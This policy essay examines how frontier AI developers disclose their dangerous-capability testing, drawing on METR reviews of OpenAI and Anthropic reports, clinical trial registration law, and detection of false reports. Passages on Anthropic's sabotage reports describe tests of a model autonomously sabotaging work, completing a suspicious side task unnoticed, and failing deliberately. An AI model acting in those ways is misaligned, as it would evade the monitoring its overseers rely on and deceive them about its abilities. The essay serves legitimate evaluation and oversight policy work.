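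McCaslin and colleagues give a developer full credit for stating whether it registered in advance how it would interpret its results, and they allow it to register privately with a credible outside body. A developer could also file its stopping rule privately with an independent evaluator before testing began, and the evaluator could later say whether the testers had followed it.

### The gpt-oss review

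The closest real example of attestation for elicitation came in 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. To estimate how dangerous malicious users could make the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. It published its method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Before the release, it also gave outside reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from an earlier model trained in the same way.

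According to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. OpenAI adopted five of those seven, including all four that METR considered urgent. For example, METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, and OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts' scores. OpenAI also published the effect of a larger inference budget on one test, and results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing.

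This is good evidence that confidential review can improve elicitation while there is still time to change the test. The public also learned that outsiders had read a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and asked for improvements.

METR couldn't say whether the model was below OpenAI's danger threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds internally, but did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

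OpenAI had the right to approve METR's published account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. That reference concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear thresholds, the one urgent recommendation that METR judged only partly addressed.

### What METR learned from unredacted risk reports

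Anthropic has gone further by letting METR read complete risk reports, which cover wider questions than a single capability test but whose conclusions depend partly on what a model can't do. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's report covered the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

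METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and describes the redactions in more detail. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. For each passage, METR checked what kind of material it contained, whether Anthropic's stated reason was accurate, whether the public's interest outweighed the company's, and whether the passage affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

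METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though part of one passage could safely have been published. Ordinary readers could not have reached that conclusion because they could not see the passages. The conclusion covers only text that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether each answer should have been public.

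Some of Anthropic's private answers changed METR's view of particular tests. One test measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had called the score an approximate upper bound on what the model could do with the best elicitation, but METR expected that more training could raise it. Anthropic then disclosed problems with the experiments and said the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but METR also thought undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely.

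In another case, review settled a complaint about disclosure without improving the test. Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.6 was "clearly under-elicited" on a test of rare, deliberate failures, but did not report the score. METR asked about it, learned privately that performance was low, and dropped its complaint. Readers of the review now know that the score was low, but a low score from a poorly elicited model is weak evidence of safety.

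METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator reviewing a model before launch wouldn't have that evidence, so it would need stronger tests.

### An error that outsiders couldn't have found

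Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based one of its main claims on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The model's system card disclosed that five had initially answered differently and that the company had followed up with them.

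METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore called the published result inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also saw the survey form, on which the lowest answer was a probability below 50%, so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was no chance.

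METR doubted that employees could judge how much a model they had barely used might improve with better elicitation. It found the report's evidence inadequate but, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use, still agreed that the risk was very low. Readers who saw only that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would not know how little the report contributed to that agreement. Evaluators should therefore state in an attestation which evidence persuaded them.

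### Evaluators who depend on developers

METR depends more on developers' cooperation than on their money. It is funded by donations, and its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and tokens to run them, and a company that disliked a review could decline the next one.

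Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the February 2026 risk report. It did not, and the only change it obtained was a rewording of one minor point in the sabotage review. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a review. Even an unused veto matters, because readers of a favourable review can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one.

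For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. No company could veto the final report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. The companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR told readers about this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

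METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It rarely challenged their redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but such comparisons are one of the main benefits of public reporting, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid them.

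A law could fix some of this. If every large developer needed an attestation, none could quietly withdraw, because readers would notice the missing attestation. A regulator could choose the evaluator, require the developer to share its thresholds and original records, and make the evaluator list anything the developer refused to provide. Developers would still need some way to remove dangerous details from the published opinion.

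A mandate would also need more evaluators. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR also provides technical help to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator and a developer may rely on the same small group of experts. If those experts overlooked a fault in a scaffold, both the regulator and the developer could miss it.

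Timing is also a problem. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's latest report but had not done so. METR published reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. Reviews that arrive two or three months later can improve the next report, but are too late for anyone deciding whether to rely on a newly released model.

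Evaluators can leak secrets as well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but the risk of theft grows with each extra organisation that holds a fine-tuning recipe.

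### A tier for each item

In this table, "confidential" means the developer gives the material to the regulator and an independent evaluator, and the evaluator publishes its opinion. The assignments apply to a model that the developer is releasing. The case for keeping performance figures confidential is stronger for a model that the developer uses only internally.

| Item | Tier | Reason | Main dissent |
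|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Public, except for weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Readers can't interpret a score without knowing what the developer tested | A list of safeguards could help attackers look for gaps |
| Prompts | Ordinary prompts public; those that defeat refusals confidential | Many readers can spot a bad instruction, but attackers could reuse a working jailbreak | A long, carefully refined prompt might be a trade secret |
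| Sampling and attempts | Public | They are essential for reading the score and of little use to attackers or competitors | Results by number of attempts might reveal a model's weak points |
| Scaffold and tools | Description and score in a second scaffold public; custom code confidential | Two scores can expose a bad match without revealing valuable code | Outside experts might find faults in the code that a small office would miss |
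| Inference budget | Public, with scores at smaller budgets | Readers can see whether the testers stopped too early | The scores could show competitors how efficient a model is |
| Evaluation fine-tuning | Amount of data, computing power and scores before and after public; data and detailed method confidential | The data may be both dangerous and valuable | Weapons data may be too dangerous to copy even to a regulator, so officials should inspect it on the developer's systems |
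| Staff time | Public | It reveals very low effort and gives away no method | Hours are a crude measure, and developers can inflate them |
| Checks on failed runs | Number of failures by cause public; transcripts confidential | The counts reveal refusals and software faults, while transcripts may contain harmful answers | Without transcripts, the public can't check how the developer sorted the failures |
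| Dropped approaches | General names and scores public; detailed log confidential | A better result from an abandoned method can overturn a claim of safety | Knowledge of what failed can be valuable, and developers might keep fewer records |
| Rule for stopping | Public after the test; filed with the evaluator beforehand | Early filing makes it harder to invent a convenient rule later | A fixed rule might discourage testers from following up unexpected results |

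## Would a mandate improve testing or only produce paperwork?

A mandate would probably make reports more complete if someone enforced it, and it might make the tests better too. The evidence for both is indirect, because no law yet requires developers to publish a detailed account of how they elicited a model's capabilities. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to give one to the AI Office, but the Commission got its enforcement powers only in August 2026, too recently to show whether testing has improved. The closest comparison is clinical trials. Medical researchers also have reasons to hide unwelcome results, and a 2007 US law requires them to report the results of many trials.

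### When medical researchers had to commit in advance

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, and had to declare their main outcome in advance. Nobody had done this for the earlier trials.

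Registration could lower the success rate by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main one. Those 12 trials might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but it shouldn't get credit for all of it. Ordinary heart care also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Tougher comparisons probably weren't a cause, because about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Since all the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, the data can't separate registration from anything else that changed around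 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show cause. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

A developer that tries several scaffolds and publishes the most convenient score acts much like a researcher who picks the best outcome, except that the developer may want a low score. If committing in advance worked the same way in AI, reported scores on dangerous capability tests would go up. A report written after the test can't have this effect, because the developer has already made its choices by then. The law would have to make developers file their danger thresholds and stopping rules before they start testing. They couldn't file the whole method, because good testers change their prompts and tools as they learn why a model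 is failing, and holding them to their first scaffold would make under-elicitation worse.

### How many researchers obeyed the reporting law

The 2007 law gives researchers a year from the end of a trial's main measurements to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials that were due by September 2019. Researchers had reported results for 63.8% of them, and for 40.9% on time. The on-time share had stopped rising more than a year earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a trial's sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no fines. They estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion.

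Compliance may have improved a little since then. In spring 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website, compared with 36.2% in 2019, though the trials were defined differently in the two counts. The agency sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders asking them to comply voluntarily. It has agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused a petition to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

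The law looks much more successful in a different sample. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, studied the trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had posted results for 10% of the older trials, which the law didn't cover, and for all 41 of the newer trials, which it did. Of the 29 older trials without a positive result, 10 never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the newer trials lacked a positive result, so the comparison is rough, but all six did appear, one with a misleading interpretation.

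The most likely reason for the difference is that Zou and colleagues studied companies that needed the FDA's approval and knew its staff were reading their files. Experience also seems to matter. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of reporting on time compared with those with the fewest. Frontier AI developers are few, large and closely watched, so most would probably file something.

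A mandate would be harder to enforce for AI testing than for clinical trials. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because the registry listed the trials. Dangerous capability tests have no such registry, so an outsider can't tell whether a developer ran a test and didn't report it. A mandate would have to require developers to list their tests beforehand. The deadline for reporting results would also have to be much shorter than a year, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

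### How a mandate could backfire

A mandate might lead developers to test less. If a law makes a company describe every test, the company can shorten its report by running fewer tests, and it can avoid the risk of an embarrassing score by never trying a larger token budget. SB 53 doesn't prevent this. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that a company could comply by announcing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A law could also require a minimum level of effort, as the EU Code does by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, but some companies might then do no more than the minimum.

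Developers might also satisfy the wording of a checklist without disclosing what it is meant to reveal. McCaslin and colleagues made STREAM's questions specific to prevent this, but people can exploit definitions as well as vague wording. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research showing that some finished trials stayed marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. A developer could similarly avoid disclosing a run that scored too well by calling it "preparation". A law could address this by covering every scored run, including runs on practice tasks.

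A third worry is that the law would freeze methods that soon go out of date. If a 2025 rule had told developers to allow 2 million tokens per task, companies could now cite it to defend tests that end far too early. A duty to report the limit would go out of date more slowly, because the figure is useful whatever it is. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The list of things to report will still need updating, which is easier for an agency to do through guidance than for a legislature to do by passing a new law. But agencies can be slow too. The rule that clarified which trials the 2007 law covered did not take effect until 2017.

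The last worry is that safety staff would spend their time on forms. AI companies complained that SB 53 would mean needless paperwork, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who wrote that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". But Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and other companies already did.

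McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of STREAM's criteria can be met in only a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. But they didn't measure how long the reporting takes any company's staff. STREAM also omits some of the more time-consuming items in a full disclosure.

Reporting all ten items would take roughly 32 hours per test, with 24 hours to read 95 failed runs and eight to write up the rest. A developer with six tests per model would spend about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of one person's time. The sample report by McCaslin and colleagues describes six researchers who worked on elicitation for eight weeks, or about 1,900 hours. Even if that work covered all six tests, reporting would add only 10%. It would add 20% for the running example's two engineers, who spent ten days on one test. Reporting would therefore add proportionally more work for companies that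 test the least.

### Is disclosure worth anything without independent checks?

Some critics think a mandate would achieve little even if every developer obeyed it. In *New York's RAISE Act*, the lawyer John Eden predicted that the bill's original 2025 text, which would have made developers keep detailed test records, would lead to "compliance theater". He argued that no controlled test can reproduce a catastrophe that emerges only when a model reaches millions of people. This is an objection to the tests themselves, and it applies more to mass manipulation than to hacking, because testers can build a fairly realistic company network for a model to attack but can't reproduce a society. If a test predicts very little, a detailed report should at least make that easier to see.

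A more common criticism is that companies will be assessing themselves. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent" and that catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. ARI says the law has no systematic way to check what companies report, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and may reach only the worst cases.

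California lawmakers considered a stricter version of the law. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. That draft would also have required developers to say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. Neither requirement is in the final law.

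Disclosure is useful even without formal checks, though these critics are right that it isn't enough. Reed and colleagues needed only the published reports to show that three leading developers had left out basic information. Auditors also need specific claims to audit, and they can't verify a token limit that no document mentions. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and say California must strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation. The state had already started doing so by then. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports on legislation that the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for outside AI audits. Such audits will improve elicitation only if the auditors look at how the testers set up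 each test.

### How a false or thin report might come to light

An incomplete report is easy to spot if the law lists what it must contain, but false claims are harder to detect unless developers have to be specific. For example, someone can check a company's claim that its scores levelled off at 50 million tokens.

Reported figures sometimes contradict each other. A model that tried 100 tasks once each can't have solved 5.3% of them. If 41 runs each reached a limit of 2 million tokens, the test used at least 82 million tokens, so a reported total of 60 million must be wrong.

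Two documents about the same test may also conflict. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries for late-stage trials with the matching journal articles and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. An AI regulator could compare a company's confidential report with its system card and its advertising. If the company advertises that its model can work alone for 30 hours, it should be able to explain why its hacking tests stopped after one hour. These comparisons will catch careless companies more often than dishonest ones, which can make their figures match.

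A government institute could rerun part of the test on the same version of the model. Suppose it repeats 20 of the 100 hacking tasks, chosen at random, with the settings the developer reported. If the true success rate is 5%, the model would solve six or more by luck only about once in 3,000 tries, so a result like that would need an explanation. The institute has to keep the settings the same, because a higher score in a better scaffold would show that the developer tested badly, not that it lied.

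No institute has the staff to rerun every test, but random checks could still deter widespread cheating. Suppose a company runs 18 tests a year and the institute checks each one with a 10% probability. If the company falsified all 18, there would be an 85% chance that the institute checked at least one of them, but if it falsified only the most important test, the chance would be 10%. The institute should therefore check the tests behind major safety claims more often.

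Employees are the people most likely to know about an abandoned scaffold. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have protected both employees and contractors who reported problems, but late amendments narrowed the group. A tester is probably still protected, but an engineer on another team who hears about a hidden result may not be.

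Users may also get much higher scores after the release, as an outside researcher did with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The gap doesn't prove that the developer lied or was careless, because scaffolds keep improving. A fair comparison would use only tools that were available when the developer ran its test. A detailed report protects an honest developer, since nobody can accuse it of hiding, for example, a 2-million-token limit that it published. But by the time users discover the gap, the model is already in public use.

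### Small and open-weight developers

Reporting burdens small companies most. For a company with two safety staff, 190 hours is about 5% of their combined working year, and each new model would require the same time again. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this by reserving their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The Assembly committee had proposed a threshold of $100 million. Eden worried that New York would burden startups that had spent as little as $5 million on distillation, but the state has since removed that provision.

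Sharp cut-offs can also encourage avoidance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions concerns that companies might train models just below 10²⁶ operations or restructure themselves to stay under the revenue limit. Duties that increase gradually with a developer's size would be better. Every developer of a highly capable model could report the settings already in its configuration files, while only the large ones would have to pay for extra runs and read through the failures. Small sponsors had the worst record in the clinical trial data, so small AI developers may disclose more if their form is short.

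The case for disclosure is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't take them back if the tests missed something. The developer's claims are also easier to check, since anyone with enough computing power can rerun the tests. A public institute could run the main tests itself, which would save a small developer most of the work.

A mandate would be hard to enforce against developers abroad. Eden notes that if a Chinese company has no presence in the United States, New York's attorney general has no practical way to get its records or collect a fine. Alibaba, one of his examples, has released model weights that anyone can download. Governments will probably have to test models like these themselves, regardless of their disclosure laws.
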